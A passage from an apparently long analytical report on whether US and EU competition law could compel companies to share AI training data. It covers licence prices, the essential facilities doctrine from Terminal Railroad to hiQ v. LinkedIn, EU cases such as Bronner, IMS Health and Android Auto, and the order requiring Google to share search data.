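| Dotdash Meredith and OpenAI | at least $16 million a year | not disclosed |
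| *New York Times* and Amazon | $20 million to $25 million a year | several years |
| HarperCollins and Microsoft | $5,000 a book | three years |

Reuters reported the price of Google's licence in February 2024. The *Wall Street Journal* reported the prices for the *New York Times* and for News Corp, which owns the *Journal*. The length given for Google's licence comes from Reddit's February 2024 stock market filing, which valued all the data licences Reddit had signed in January at a total of $203 million over two to three years. The figure for OpenAI's Reddit licence is an outside estimate.

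Reddit sold the same posts to two competitors, so neither bought exclusive rights. This fits Radsch's finding that exclusive deals are very rare. Many of the licences let the buyer show current content in its products, so training rights alone probably cost less than the full licence.

### Whether licence fees protect the leaders

One view is that licensing protects established developers, which collected much of the web before website owners objected. OpenAI, for example, built the training set for its 2019 model GPT-2 from pages that Reddit users had recommended. A newcomer faces blocks and fees that OpenAI did not face then. A flat fee also costs a small company more per user. A fee of $60 million a year is 12 cents per user for a service with 500 million users and $60 per user for one with a million.

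The opposite view is that a licence market opens data up. A rival that could not collect Reddit's posts can buy the same posts that Google buys, and Reddit has an incentive to find more customers. On this view, a non-exclusive licence gives rivals the access that the law would otherwise have to compel, and the owner also gets paid.

The reported prices help to decide between these views. Suppose a developer bought the licences for Reddit, News Corp, Dotdash Meredith and the *New York Times* at about $60 million, $50 million, $16 million and $25 million a year. The total would be $151 million, which can be compared with several estimates of what developers spend:

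| Spending | Amount | Licences as a share |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's projected research computing, 2026 | $19 billion | 0.8% |
| A leading training run, according to Anthropic's chief executive in 2024 | about $1 billion | 15% |
| Training GPT-4 | over $100 million | up to 151% |
| Final training run of DeepSeek-V3, 2024 | $5.6 million | about 2,700% |

These fees are a minor expense for a company that can afford to compete at the frontier, and they cannot give Google or OpenAI a lasting advantage over each other. They would be far more serious for a developer that trains cheaply. DeepSeek's figure leaves out staff, earlier experiments and the purchase of chips, but even a budget ten times as large would be well below the cost of the licences. Such a developer could do without the licensed content, or start from an open-weight model as Cursor did. Nobody has published a test of how much worse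 a model gets without Reddit or News Corp content, so it is hard to say what the developer would lose.

The second view is therefore stronger for the leading developers under present law, since they license a few large collections and take most other text without paying. A general duty to pay would change that. At HarperCollins's price, licensing half a million books for three years would cost $2.5 billion, more than Anthropic's settlement. Text on the public web has millions of owners, and a small company could not negotiate with them all.

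Price also matters less when the owner competes with the buyer. Reddit and News Corp earn money from each additional licence. A licence to ROSS would have helped a company that wanted to take Westlaw's customers, and Thomson Reuters would not sell it one.

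## US courts and the refusal to share data: from railway terminals to hiQ v. LinkedIn

Thomson Reuters could turn ROSS away because American law generally lets a company, even a monopolist, choose whom it supplies. The Supreme Court stated that rule in *Colgate* (1919), and courts have made only a few exceptions since. One is the essential facilities doctrine, under which a company can have a duty to share an essential facility. Lower courts developed it from cases about railways, electricity and telephones. No American court appears to have used the doctrine to make a company share training data.

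### Railways, electricity and telephones

Twenty-four railway lines met at St. Louis, but none passed through, because the Mississippi and a group of hills stood in the way. In *United States v. Terminal Railroad Association of St. Louis* (1912), the U.S. Supreme Court described how 14 railways came to own the connecting tracks of both railway bridges, the rail ferry and the main station. Another railway could become a co-owner only if every existing owner agreed. The Court held the combination illegal and ordered the owners to let any railway join them or use the facilities on equal terms. It threatened to break up the system if they did not.

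The railway terminals case, which lawyers usually treat as the doctrine's origin, was about competitors who had joined forces and bought up the alternatives. The Court also relied heavily on the city's unusual geography. The closest parallel in AI would be several leading developers buying the main suppliers of some kind of data and shutting everyone else out, which is different from one developer keeping its own logs private.

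*Otter Tail* (1973) involved a single company, Otter Tail Power, which supplied electricity to towns. Some of the towns wanted to set up municipal systems and buy power from it wholesale, but it refused to sell. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's report *Competition and Monopoly*, the Supreme Court found no engineering obstacle and concluded that the company was only protecting its monopoly. The company had to sell power to the towns.

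Neither ruling used the phrase "essential facilities doctrine". Project DISCO, a technology industry blog, traces the name to a 1977 appeals court case, *Hecht v. Pro-Football*. The best-known version of the test comes from the Seventh Circuit's *MCI Communications Corp. v. AT&T Co* (1983). MCI was building a long-distance telephone network, but its calls had to reach customers over local lines that AT&T controlled, and AT&T refused some of the connections. To win such a case, a company must prove four things:

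1. A monopolist controls the essential facility.
2. A competitor cannot practically or reasonably duplicate it.
3. The monopolist has denied the competitor its use.
4. Providing it is feasible.

MCI won on the local lines, which its president said would be "physically impossible" to duplicate. It also wanted to connect to AT&T's long-distance lines to offer calls to cities its own network did not reach. It lost that part of the case because its business was building such lines itself. A competitor that is already building its own version of an asset will therefore find it hard to show that the asset is essential.

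### From Aspen Skiing to linkLine

In *Aspen Skiing* (1985), one company owned three of the four ski areas at Aspen, Colorado, and a smaller rival owned the fourth. The two sold a joint ticket for years until the larger company cancelled it. The rival offered to buy the larger company's tickets at full retail price, but the company refused. The Supreme Court upheld a jury verdict for the rival. The larger company had given up money by refusing full-price sales, and the jury could infer that it did so to weaken its competitor. The appeals court had also relied on the essential facilities doctrine, but the Supreme Court declined to consider it.

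The Court became much more cautious in *Verizon Communications Inc. v. Law Offices of Trinko*. A 1996 law required local telephone companies to share their networks with new competitors, and regulators penalised Verizon for handling competitors' orders badly. A law firm that was a customer of AT&T, one of those competitors, then sued Verizon under antitrust law. Scalia (2004) wrote the opinion rejecting the claim. Verizon had never dealt with these competitors voluntarily, so its poor service did not suggest that it was giving up profits to harm them, as the ski company had. The essential facilities doctrine would not have helped the law firm either, because the 1996 law already gave the competitors access.

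"We have never recognized such a doctrine," Scalia wrote in *Trinko*, in a passage quoted in the Heritage Foundation's *Justice Scalia, Monopolization, and Economic Efficiency*. The conservative think tank concludes that the opinion largely destroyed the essential facilities doctrine. That is a slight overstatement, since the Court also said it had no need to repudiate the doctrine. The Court had never had to adopt it, because it decided each of the earlier cases on other grounds, such as an illegal combination or a sacrifice of profits, and in *Trinko* it also gave reasons not to adopt it.

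Five years later, *linkLine* (2009) dealt with prices. AT&T sold wholesale connections to internet providers and competed with them for household customers. The providers complained that the gap between its wholesale and retail prices was too small for them to survive. If AT&T charged them $25 a month for a line and households $26, for example, they would have $1 to cover their other costs. The Court held that a company with no antitrust duty to sell wholesale has no duty to leave its rivals a margin, as long as its retail price is not unlawfully low. A data holder with no duty to share can likewise ask a price that no rival could afford.

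*Trinko* did not overrule *Aspen Skiing*, but placed it at the "outer boundary" of the law. *Antitrust*, a lawyers' magazine, observes that even the three justices who did not join Scalia's opinion said nothing in favour of *Aspen Skiing*. Lower courts can also still apply the essential facilities doctrine, and the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, still recognises it. That court reads *Aspen Skiing* as requiring three things: the company ended a voluntary and profitable arrangement, its only conceivable reason was to earn more later by excluding competition, and it already sells the same product to similar customers.

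Under these conditions, a data holder's legal risk depends heavily on whether it has shared data before. Reddit sells its posts to Google and OpenAI, so if it cut one of them off, that company could at least argue a claim under *Aspen Skiing*. A company that has never let anyone see its user logs is safer. The U.S. Department of Justice's report warned that a duty to keep dealing could discourage companies from starting, and the warning applies well to data, because a company's safest course is never to share any.

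### Areeda's objections and the replies

Phillip Areeda, a leading antitrust scholar, wrote the best-known attack on the doctrine in 1990. He called it "less a doctrine than an epithet", because it told courts that there were exceptions to the right to keep one's creations without telling them what the exceptions were. He thought compulsory access should be very rare, and that courts should not order sharing they could not explain or supervise. *Trinko* cited him and, besides warning that forced sharing discourages investment, raised two further objections:

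- **Prices.** A judge who orders sharing must also decide the price and the other terms, and keep adjusting them as costs change.
- **Collusion.** Competitors that have to negotiate with each other may use the occasion to fix prices or divide up customers.

The U.S. Department of Justice agreed with most of this in a report that concluded antitrust enforcers should largely leave refusals to deal alone. It withdrew the report in 2009, so the conclusion is no longer official policy. The report criticized the essential facilities doctrine for not requiring proof that access would substantially improve competition. That criticism is especially relevant to data, because Google's click-and-query data might pass the four-part test even if access to it would do little to help Bing compete.

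Defenders of the doctrine have answered the objections about investment and prices. Economist Steven Salop said at the department's hearings that monopolists already have weaker incentives to innovate. Several witnesses pointed out that a court can sometimes set prices by copying the terms on which the owner supplies other customers. A court could do this easily for Reddit's posts, which have at least two buyers, but much less easily for private chat logs, which have no market price.

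Salop also proposed a price that would compensate the monopolist for the profit it loses when customers move to the rival. Suppose a monopolist makes $30 a year from each customer, and every customer who leaves would go to a rival that depends on the monopolist's data. The rival would pay the monopolist $30 a year for each of them. The monopolist would lose nothing by sharing, so it would have the same reason to invest as before, which answers the investment objection. But the rival could profit only by being more efficient or offering something better, and prices might not fall much, so the proposal gives up much of what people usually hope to gain from sharing.

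Law professors Brett Frischmann and Spencer Weber Waller make a broader case for the doctrine. They compare essential facilities to roads and other infrastructure, which are valuable mainly because many people can use them to produce many different things. In their view, software, the internet or even an idea could qualify. The argument partly suits data, which is non-rivalrous (one developer's use doesn't prevent another's). It is weaker for data that developers must pay for, such as expert tasks, because governments usually fund roads through taxes, whereas a developer has to recover the cost from its customers.

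The objection about collusion is weaker for data than for telephone networks. A competitor that receives a copy of a dataset needs little further contact with the owner, and a court could publish standard terms to reduce bargaining. Sharing fresh search logs, however, would require a continuing supply that someone would have to supervise.

### hiQ v. LinkedIn

The closest American case about data is hiQ v. LinkedIn. hiQ Labs collected public profiles from LinkedIn, the professional social network, and sold employers two services that analysed them. Keeper predicted which employees competitors were most likely to recruit, and Skill Mapper summarised the skills of a company's staff. In May 2017 LinkedIn sent hiQ a letter demanding that it stop, and the next month LinkedIn blocked hiQ's access. hiQ said LinkedIn had developed a competing service.

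hiQ sued and quickly won a preliminary injunction, *Order Granting Plaintiff's Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (Chen, 2017), which kept its access open while the case continued. It added antitrust claims later. It argued that LinkedIn had over 75% of American users of professional networks and was using that position to take over the market for "people analytics", services like hiQ's. LinkedIn had also cut off other analytics companies, hiQ said, while still admitting Google and Bing.

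Judge Edward Chen of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California dismissed hiQ's antitrust claims in September 2020. His *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendant's Motion to Dismiss* considers seven theories, including tying and boycotts, and rejects all of them as hiQ had presented them. Two of them, refusal to deal and essential facilities, matter for training data.

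To establish a refusal to deal, hiQ had to show that LinkedIn had ended a voluntary business relationship. Its evidence was that LinkedIn employees had attended hiQ's conferences since 2015, knew what hiQ was doing, and in one case had accepted an award there. Chen replied that tolerating a company's data collection is different from doing business with it. hiQ also had not shown that LinkedIn gave up any short-term profit, for example because employers stopped using LinkedIn once hiQ had lost access. Most claims based on web crawling would fail in the same way, because a developer that has copied a website for years without a contract has no business relationship for the website to end.

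The essential facilities claim failed at an earlier step. Under Ninth Circuit law, a facility is essential only if controlling it gives the owner the power to eliminate competition in the market where the rival wants to compete. Judge Chen could not tell whether LinkedIn had that power, because hiQ had not properly defined the people analytics market. It was unclear whether employers could use their own performance reviews and résumés instead, or whether analytics companies could use Facebook, Google or industry directories. hiQ said that LinkedIn was in practice the only useful public source, but its complaint contained no specific facts to support this.

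Chen was sceptical of the refusal-to-deal theory but gave hiQ four weeks to improve both claims. hiQ never did, as LinkedIn (2020) noted in its answer to the complaint. It may have seen little point, since the injunction already protected its access. The case ended in 2022 when the companies agreed to a $500,000 judgment against hiQ, after Chen had found that hiQ breached LinkedIn's terms of use.

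No court therefore decided whether LinkedIn's profiles were an essential facility. But the ruling indicates that a developer would have to name the product it wants to sell, identify the other data it could use, and show with evidence why that data would be inadequate. The natural evidence would be a test comparing models trained with and without the disputed data, but hardly anyone has published one.

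LinkedIn's paying subscribers also lost at first, when a federal judge rejected their monopolisation claims but let them revise the complaint, according to Law360's *LinkedIn Data Access Limits Not Anti-Competitive, Judge Says*.

### Platforms that open their data and then close it

Twitter and Facebook both gave outside companies access to data and later withdrew it, which looks more like *Aspen Skiing* than hiQ's case does. PeopleBrowsr, an analytics company, had paid for Twitter's full stream of public posts. When Twitter moved to end this access in 2012, PeopleBrowsr sued under California law and won a temporary order that preserved it. The companies settled in April 2013, without a ruling on whether Twitter had to supply a competitor, and PeopleBrowsr kept its access until the end of that year.

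Facebook let outside apps use some of its features and data, for example to help people find their friends, but for several years it barred apps that competed with it. New York and dozens of other states challenged that policy in *New York v. Facebook*, which Judge James Boasberg dismissed in June 2021. He held that a general policy of not dealing with competitors is lawful. Cutting off a particular rival that already had access might be unlawful under *Aspen Skiing*, but Facebook made the relevant decisions around 2013, too long before the states sued. An appeals court upheld the dismissal in 2023.

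A developer that loses access to a platform's data would therefore do best to sue quickly and show that it had a real, paid arrangement. Even then, it would be asking to restore its earlier access, and *Aspen Skiing* does not help a newcomer that never had access.

### The MCI test applied to training data

The table gives a rough judgement on each of the four elements, based on the evidence about each kind of data.

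| Element | Search logs | Pre-training text | Post-training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| A monopolist controls it | Yes, for Google | No, with possible local exceptions | Doubtful |
| Rivals cannot reasonably duplicate it | Yes for small search engines, doubtful for Bing | Mostly no | No for expert tasks, perhaps for user feedback |
| The owner denies access | Less clear since the 2025 order | Depends on the owner | Usually, for user feedback |
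| Sharing is feasible | Yes, with privacy safeguards | Usually, if the owner holds the rights | Only in part |

Search logs come closest to being an essential facility. A court has found that Google is a monopolist, and a small search engine cannot collect enough clicks on rare queries by itself. Microsoft has a weaker claim because it already runs a large search engine and collects its own clicks. MCI's claim to long-distance lines failed for much the same reason. Bing's desktop results are also nearly as good as Google's, so it would be hard to prove that controlling the logs lets Google eliminate competition.

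A claim for search logs has two further problems. First, the *Brief for the United States and Federal Trade Commission as Amici Curiae*, filed in *Trinko*, describes the doctrine as concerning a monopolist that supplies an input to a related market, such as AT&T's local lines for long-distance calls. A search engine that wants Google's logs competes in the same market where Google collects them. A chatbot developer could say it is in a different market, but it would then have to prove that other data would not be enough, which hiQ could not do. Second, the 2025 judgment against Google now gives approved competitors some of the data. Google could argue from *Trinko* that the doctrine has no purpose where rivals already have access, at least for the data and companies that the judgment covers.

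Pre-training text does not meet the first two elements of the essential facilities test. No monopolist controls the public web, and developers have substitutes for most private text. An exclusive archive in a small language could be an exception if its owner had a monopoly in some market that depended on the archive.

Copyright is another obstacle to obtaining licensed text. In *Data General v. Grumman* (1994), the First Circuit presumed that a copyright owner has a valid business reason for refusing to let others use its work. The Ninth Circuit applies the same presumption to patents. A rival can rebut it by showing that the owner's stated reason is a pretext, as repair companies did against Kodak. Thomson Reuters would begin with this presumption in its favor if another company in ROSS's position demanded its headnotes.

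Whether post-training data could qualify as an essential facility depends on who made it. A developer with money can commission its own expert tasks, so a claim for access to a rival's would fail the requirement that competitors be unable to duplicate the facility. User feedback is harder to reproduce, and its owners rarely share it. But Cursor, which collects such feedback, has no monopoly, and its main competitors collect feedback from their own coding tools. A claim against OpenAI for access to ChatGPT conversations would be stronger on market share, though its rivals have built comparable models without those conversations.

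Feasibility is also a problem for user feedback. A company could hand over old records after removing personal details and its customers' secrets. But a competitor could not train on them as Cursor does unless a court ordered the company to test the competitor's models on the company's customers. That would be much closer to running the business than to sharing an asset, and a judge would probably not agree to supervise it.

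### Proposals to revive the doctrine

Some lawyers and politicians want to reverse the trend since *Trinko*. In 2020 the Democratic staff of a House of Representatives committee recommended that Congress revive the essential facilities doctrine for large digital platforms. Angelini's *Reviving the Essential Facilities Doctrine* proposes using it against Apple's App Store. The App Store is a better candidate than most training data because Apple controls a single point through which developers reach iPhone users, whereas an AI developer can usually find another source of text.

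Abbott opposes extending the doctrine to AI data partly because judges would have to decide which datasets are essential while protecting privacy, intellectual property and data quality. Barnett (2026), in *A "Minority Report" on Antitrust Policy in the Generative AI Ecosystem*, sees little basis for antitrust intervention in generative AI at this stage and wants stronger copyright protection for the content that developers copy. His proposal would give owners more control over text, which would reward people for producing it but could also increase what newcomers have to pay.

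Congress could change the law directly and would not have to keep the four-part test. Without a new statute, a plaintiff would have to persuade judges bound by *Trinko*. The order that Google share search data partly avoids this difficulty because it is a remedy for Google's illegal default contracts. Even so, the Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks DC Circuit to Reject Decree That Exceeds the Equitable Bounds* (2026) argues that the order conflicts with *Trinko*. The foundation, a free-market legal group, says the judge created duties to deal that have no causal connection to Google's violations.

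## EU courts and the refusal to share data: from television listings to Android Auto

In Europe, too, companies are normally free to choose whom they supply, but EU courts have made more exceptions than American courts have. They apply Article 102 of the EU treaty, which forbids dominant companies from abusing their position. The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, upheld a duty to license data in 1995 and has since explained several times when such a duty exists. A rival does not have to show that the dominant company ended an earlier deal or gave up short-term profit.

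EU law also gives rivals more protection on price. After *linkLine*, an American company with no duty to sell wholesale may set prices that leave its rivals no margin. EU courts treat such a margin squeeze as an abuse in its own right, even when the rivals could manage without the wholesale product.

### Television listings and newspaper delivery

Magill, a Dublin publisher, wanted to sell a weekly guide to all the television channels available in Ireland. Each broadcaster published a guide to its own programmes and used its copyright in the listings to stop Magill. In *Magill* (1995), the Court of Justice held that refusing to license the listings was an abuse. Nobody could produce a general guide without them, viewers wanted one, and the broadcasters had no good reason to refuse. A broadcaster has to draw up a schedule anyway, so a duty to license it was unlikely to discourage anyone from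 making programmes, and the same argument applies to search logs.

The Court was stricter in *Bronner* (1998). Oscar Bronner published an Austrian newspaper, *Der Standard*, and offered to pay a much larger publisher, Mediaprint, to deliver it through the country's only national home-delivery network. Mediaprint refused. The Court said that refusing access is an abuse only under these conditions:

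1. Access is indispensable to the company asking for it, because there is no actual or potential substitute.
2. The refusal is likely to eliminate all competition from that company.
3. The owner has no objective justification.

Bronner could sell newspapers by post and in shops, which counted as substitutes for home delivery even though they were worse. He also could not rely on his newspaper's small circulation, because he had to show that a second home-delivery network would be unprofitable even for a publisher about as large as Mediaprint.

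This rule about size is hard to apply to data that a company collects from its users. A search engine as large as Google would collect similar click records, but a rival can reach that size only by winning a large share of Google's users, and it may need Google's records to win them. *Bronner* does not settle whether a court should count the difficulty of winning those users when deciding whether a rival could duplicate the records.

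### IMS Health and the map of 1,860 bricks

IMS Health sold drug companies reports on sales of each medicine in Germany, broken down into 1,860 areas called bricks. The European Court of Justice's judgment in *IMS Health* (2004) and the accompanying legal opinion describe how drug companies came to depend on this way of dividing the country.

In the 1970s IMS used 418 areas that mostly followed district boundaries. Drug companies needed more detail, so IMS moved to 1,000 areas in 1989 and 1,845 in 1993, when Germany introduced five-digit postcodes. It had 1,860 by January 2000. IMS took into account population, transport links and the location of pharmacies and surgeries when it drew the boundaries. Its customers suggested changes through a working group that met twice a year, though IMS and its competitor disagreed about how much influence the group had. IMS also gave the map away to pharmacies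 and surgeries, which helped make it the industry standard.

A former IMS manager founded a competitor, which first tried to sell reports based on 2,201 areas. Customers were reluctant, so it switched to maps very similar to IMS's. IMS sued for breach of copyright and won an injunction in Frankfurt. NDC Health, which had bought the competitor, asked for a licence, and IMS refused. NDC had its own sales data but could not present it in the form that customers used.

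The European Commission found several reasons why drug companies would not change maps. The companies needed to compare new sales figures with old ones, and converting the figures was expensive. They had built their internal software around the bricks. Their sales representatives' territories were also made up of bricks, sometimes by contract, and new boundaries could separate representatives from doctors they knew.

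In July 2001 the Commission ordered IMS to license the map to its existing competitors in return for royalties. A judge suspended the order in October, and the Commission withdrew it in 2003 because the matter was no longer urgent. Meanwhile, the Frankfurt court had asked the Court of Justice when a refusal like this was an abuse.

The European Court of Justice told the German court that, in deciding whether the map was indispensable, it should consider how far customers had helped to design the map and what it would cost them to switch. If a drug company had to spend €1 million to adapt to a new map, a competitor would have to make its reports €1 million cheaper over the life of the contract, and might be unable to make a profit at any scale. Involving customers may have been good competition, as IMS argued, but it could also have made them more dependent on the map.

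IMS also argued that NDC wanted to compete in the same market, not in a separate one that depended on the map. The Court held that two connected stages of production were enough, even if nobody had ever sold the first stage separately. Here the stages were the map and the reports based on it. This helps a search engine that wants Google's logs, because a court could treat the logs as one stage and the search service as the next. In the United States, it would be a serious obstacle that both companies compete in search.

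The Court confirmed an extra condition for intellectual property, which it took from *Magill*. The company asking for a licence must intend to offer a new product that the owner does not offer and that consumers may want. A product that essentially copies the owner's is not enough. The Court did not define "new product", as Mondaq's *IMS Health ECJ rules on compulsory licensing* points out. It set out the test but left the facts to the German court, so it did not decide whether IMS had broken the law.

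The case shows that a competitor with plenty of data can still be shut out by the way an industry organises data. Something similar could happen in AI if, for example, hospitals built their systems around one developer's scheme for labelling medical scans. But this reasoning applies only if customers depend on the scheme. ROSS's users never saw a Westlaw headnote, so lawyers' familiarity with headnotes would not have made the headnotes indispensable to ROSS.

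### Microsoft and the looser test

Most office computers ran Windows, and makers of competing server software needed technical information from Microsoft to make their products work properly with those computers. In 2004 the Commission fined Microsoft €497 million for withholding this information and for tying its Media Player to Windows (Reuters, *Google loses fight on Android Auto access, bodes ill for Big Tech*, 2025). The EU's lower court, now called the General Court, upheld the decision in *Microsoft* (2007).

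In *Microsoft*, the General Court made the conditions easier to meet. *A Landmark Judgment in the Refusal to Deal Doctrine* (Fahraeus and Preti, 2026) explains that an alternative counted as a substitute only if it put competitors on an equal footing with Microsoft, whereas in *Bronner* a worse alternative had been enough to defeat the claim. Microsoft also could not defend itself by pointing to competitors that survived in small niches. The court accepted that a refusal could harm consumers by limiting technical development, so the rivals did not have to identify one particular new product.

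The difference matters for data because the clicks a small search engine collects itself might count as a substitute under *Bronner* but would hardly put it on an equal footing with Google.

### Android Auto

Android Auto lets drivers use phone apps on a car's built-in screen. In 2018 the energy company Enel launched JuicePass, an app for finding and reserving charging points, and asked Google to make it work with Android Auto. Google refused, saying that it supported only media and messaging apps from other developers. It later cited security and the resources needed to build a new template, which is the software that adapts a type of app to the car's screen. Google's own Maps and Waze apps already worked on Android Auto. Italy's competition authority, the AGCM, fined Google more than €102 million in 2021.

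JuicePass would probably have lost under *Bronner*, because drivers could use it on their phones. In *Alphabet v. AGCM*, decided on 25 February 2025, the Court of Justice held that indispensability is not required if the owner developed its platform for other companies to use as well. It can be enough that the platform makes the other company's app more attractive to consumers (Court of Justice of the European Union, *A refusal by an undertaking in a dominant position*, 2025). An authority must still show that the refusal could harm competition, but the app's continued growth does not rule out such harm.

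The Court reasoned that the owner of such a platform has already chosen to deal with others, so a duty to admit one more company interferes less with its property and its incentive to invest. The owner can refuse if access would endanger the platform's security or is technically impossible. Otherwise it must build the missing template within a reasonable time and may charge an appropriate fee.

Italy's highest administrative court applied the ruling in October 2025 and upheld the decision against Google, but ordered the authority to recalculate the fine. The court noted that drivers could use the phone app only when the car was stationary. Fahraeus and Preti think this reintroduced a form of indispensability, as evidence that the refusal could harm competition.

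Lawyers disagree about how much the ruling changed. In Chillin'Competition's *What Lukoil means for the refusal to deal doctrines* (2026) and the discussion below it, Pablo Ibáñez Colomo argues that *Magill* and *Bronner* would now be decided differently. The broadcasters already licensed their listings to newspapers, and Mediaprint already delivered another publisher's paper, so neither had kept its asset to itself. Luc Peeperkorn replies that Mediaprint both printed and delivered that paper, whereas Bronner wanted only delivery.

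Castillo de la Torre (2025), in *Android Auto (C-233/23)*, argues that *Bronner* was always an exception and lists earlier cases in which the courts did not apply it. He is a director in the Commission's Legal Service, writing in a personal capacity, and the Commission benefits from a narrow reading of *Bronner*. Ibáñez Colomo has the better argument about outright refusals. In most of the earlier cases, the dominant company had already given the rival some access and then made the terms worse, whereas Google had never allowed JuicePass onto Android Auto.

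### The Commission's guidelines

On 3 September 2026, two years after publishing a draft, the European Commission adopted its first full guidelines on how dominant companies can unlawfully exclude competitors. According to its *Application of Article 102 TFEU*, the Commission has withdrawn its 2009 guidance on enforcement priorities. The new guidelines bind the Commission but not the courts.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the application of Article 102 of the Treaty* (2026) name data as a possible barrier to entry, with AI development as an example, and list data among the inputs that a company may have to share. They apply the strict *Bronner* conditions only when a company developed an input solely for its own use. In other cases, the Commission asks whether a restriction departs from normal competition and could exclude rivals. Even when *Bronner* applies, the Commission follows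 *Microsoft* in accepting that a marginal presence in a niche is not effective competition. But it keeps *Bronner*'s rule that a substitute normally defeats a claim even if it is less advantageous.

Another exception comes from *Lukoil*, a December 2025 ruling about fuel infrastructure in Bulgaria. If legislation or a contract already limits a company's freedom to decide who gets access, the company cannot rely on the strict conditions. Google may be in this position with its search data, because the DMA already requires it to share some of that data. In *Trinko*, by contrast, American courts treated a law that already gave competitors access as a reason not to add an antitrust duty.

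Under *Lukoil*, a company that buys an asset at a competitive price can also rely on the *Bronner* conditions as if it had built the asset itself. A developer that bought a dataset in a competitive sale would therefore have the same protection as the company that collected it.

### Whether a training dataset could be an open platform

One argument for treating some datasets like Android Auto is that the Court's reasoning covers infrastructure in general. Fahraeus and Preti accept that the Court seems to have intended this breadth, though they think it unwise. The guidelines also support the argument, since they treat data as an input. A company that assembles a dataset to license it has planned from the start to let others use it and to recover its investment through fees, so requiring it to serve one more customer on similar terms would do little to weaken its incentive to invest. If such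 a company were dominant and licensed its data to every AI developer except one that competed with it, the excluded developer would have a plausible claim without proving that the data was indispensable.

The argument against applying Android Auto to training data is that few companies collect the data for third parties to use. Reddit built its forums for conversation and began selling posts to AI developers much later. Castillo de la Torre emphasises what the company intended when it decided to develop the asset, and on that reading later licences would not turn the forums into an open platform. Fahraeus and Preti add that the distinction between open and closed platforms is unclear even for software, since the first iPhone did not run third-party apps and Apple opened it to them afterwards.

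A dataset also differs from a platform in how its owner benefits from sharing it. More apps make Android Auto more attractive to drivers, so Google usually gains by admitting them. Licensing Reddit's posts earns Reddit a fee but does not improve the posts. Sharing data with a direct competitor could cost the owner more than the fee brings in. A rule that treated one licence as opening the data to everyone would also discourage owners from granting a first licence, much as *Aspen Skiing* may discourage firms from starting to cooperate with rivals.

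The argument for access is convincing for datasets made to be licensed, and doubtful for material that its owner only later began to license. It fails for ChatGPT conversations or Cursor's records of accepted suggestions if the companies keep them for themselves. *Bronner* would usually still protect the companies that hold the most valuable private data.

### The German rule on access to data

Germany has put data into its competition statute. Since January 2021, section 19(2) no. 4 of the German competition act has listed data alongside networks and other infrastructure. A dominant company commits an abuse if it refuses access for adequate payment and these conditions are met:

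- Access is objectively necessary to operate in an upstream or downstream market.
- The refusal threatens to eliminate effective competition in that market.
- The company has no objective justification.

A claimant in Germany therefore does not have to argue that a dataset can count as a facility, but it still has to prove that it needs the data, which is usually harder. The provision has no separate new-product condition, although a court might consider intellectual property when deciding whether a refusal was justified.

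Section 20(1a) also covers some companies that are not dominant. If another business depends on their data, refusing to grant access for adequate payment may be unlawful even if nobody has traded that data before. This could matter for specialised AI, where a software supplier may hold the only good records of a particular kind of work without dominating a market. German courts and authorities do not appear to have used either provision to order access to a training dataset.

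### The EU tests applied to training data

No EU court appears to have ruled on access to training data either. *Antitrust in artificial intelligence infrastructure* (Zheng, 2025) describes authorities in the EU, the United States and China as cautious about investigating possible abuses in AI. The judgement in the table is therefore rough, as it is for the American test.

| Data | Likely result in the EU | Difference from the US |
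|---|---|---|
| Search logs | Reasonable claim for small search engines, weaker for Microsoft | Competing in the same market is less of an obstacle, and existing regulation may help |
| Public pre-training text | No claim | None |
| Licensed text | Possible claim against a dominant owner | Copyright gives the owner less protection |
| Expert tasks | No claim | None |
| User feedback | Probably no claim | The owner may have to do more technical work if a claim succeeds |

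The case for compelled sharing is again strongest for search logs. Google is dominant, and a small search engine could still bring a claim even if it survived in a niche. The main difficulty is whether the small engine's own click data counts as a substitute, a question on which *Bronner* and *Microsoft* support different answers. If the DMA's duty removes the need to prove indispensability, the small engine only has to show that withholding the data departs from normal competition and could exclude it. The Cliqz experiment would be useful evidence. Microsoft itself would have more trouble as a claimant, as it would in the United States.

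Claims for public text and expert tasks fail for the same reasons as in the United States. Licensed text is different. American courts presume that a copyright owner has a valid reason to refuse, but in the EU the owner of an indispensable archive might have to license it to a developer with a new product. An AI assistant is a new product if the owner only publishes news. The owner would also have to be dominant, which the European Commission considers generally unlikely below a 40% market share. That rules out most publishers, though perhaps not the owner of the main news archive in a small language.

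A claim for access to ChatGPT's conversations would probably fail. OpenAI might be dominant in chatbots, since a share of 50% or more over a long period is usually strong evidence of dominance, but the Commission gives market shares less weight in fast-growing markets. OpenAI's rivals have also competed without the conversations, so the conversations are not indispensable.

If a claim for user feedback succeeded, EU law could require more of the owner than American law. Under *Alphabet v. AGCM*, a platform owner must build something new for a competitor, and in earlier cases dominant companies had to write technical documents or change their computer systems. A court could therefore order the owner to clean and format its records. Cursor's method would also require the owner to test a competitor's model on its own customers. That goes well beyond building a template, and the owner could object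 that it endangered the security of its service.

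## The US order that Google share search data

No American court has held that Google's search data is an essential facility. Google must share some of it because the company broke antitrust law with exclusive contracts that made it the default search engine, and it gained data through those contracts. Judge Mehta found Google liable in 2024, decided on the remedies in September 2025 and entered the final judgment on 5 December.

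### The fruits of the illegal contracts

A court that finds an illegal monopoly can stop the illegal conduct and also deny the company the "fruits", meaning whatever it gained by breaking the law. Google's exclusive contracts covered about half of American searches, and each search gave Google a record that a competitor did not get. Mehta reasoned that ending the exclusive terms would leave Google with this gain. Phone makers and browser developers would probably still choose Google, because its results were the best.

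Google objected that nobody had worked out how much of its data came from the contracts. Google already had 80% of American queries in 2009, before the period covered by the case. The judge replied that no precedent requires such a calculation.

The contracts' effect on rivals' query numbers can be estimated roughly. Google's share of queries rose to 89.2% by 2020. If it had stayed at 80%, rivals would have had nearly twice as many queries, but still only a quarter as many as Google. The contracts may have mattered more than this, since real competition could have pushed Google below 80%, or less, since Google kept improving its product and Microsoft was slow to move into mobile search.

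A competitor could not get OpenAI's huge store of ChatGPT conversations on the same legal basis without first proving that OpenAI had gained them by breaking antitrust law. Once a company has lost such a case, however, the threshold for making it share data is fairly low. In the opinion accompanying the judgment, the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia noted that courts resolve doubts about the remedy in the government's favour. The government did not have to prove that rivals were unable to compete without Google's data, whereas hiQ would have had to prove this about LinkedIn's profiles.

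The government also wanted Google to sell its Chrome browser, which brings in about 20% of American searches. Mehta refused because a forced sale requires stronger evidence that the illegal conduct caused the monopoly, and Google's lawful advantages made the cause too uncertain.

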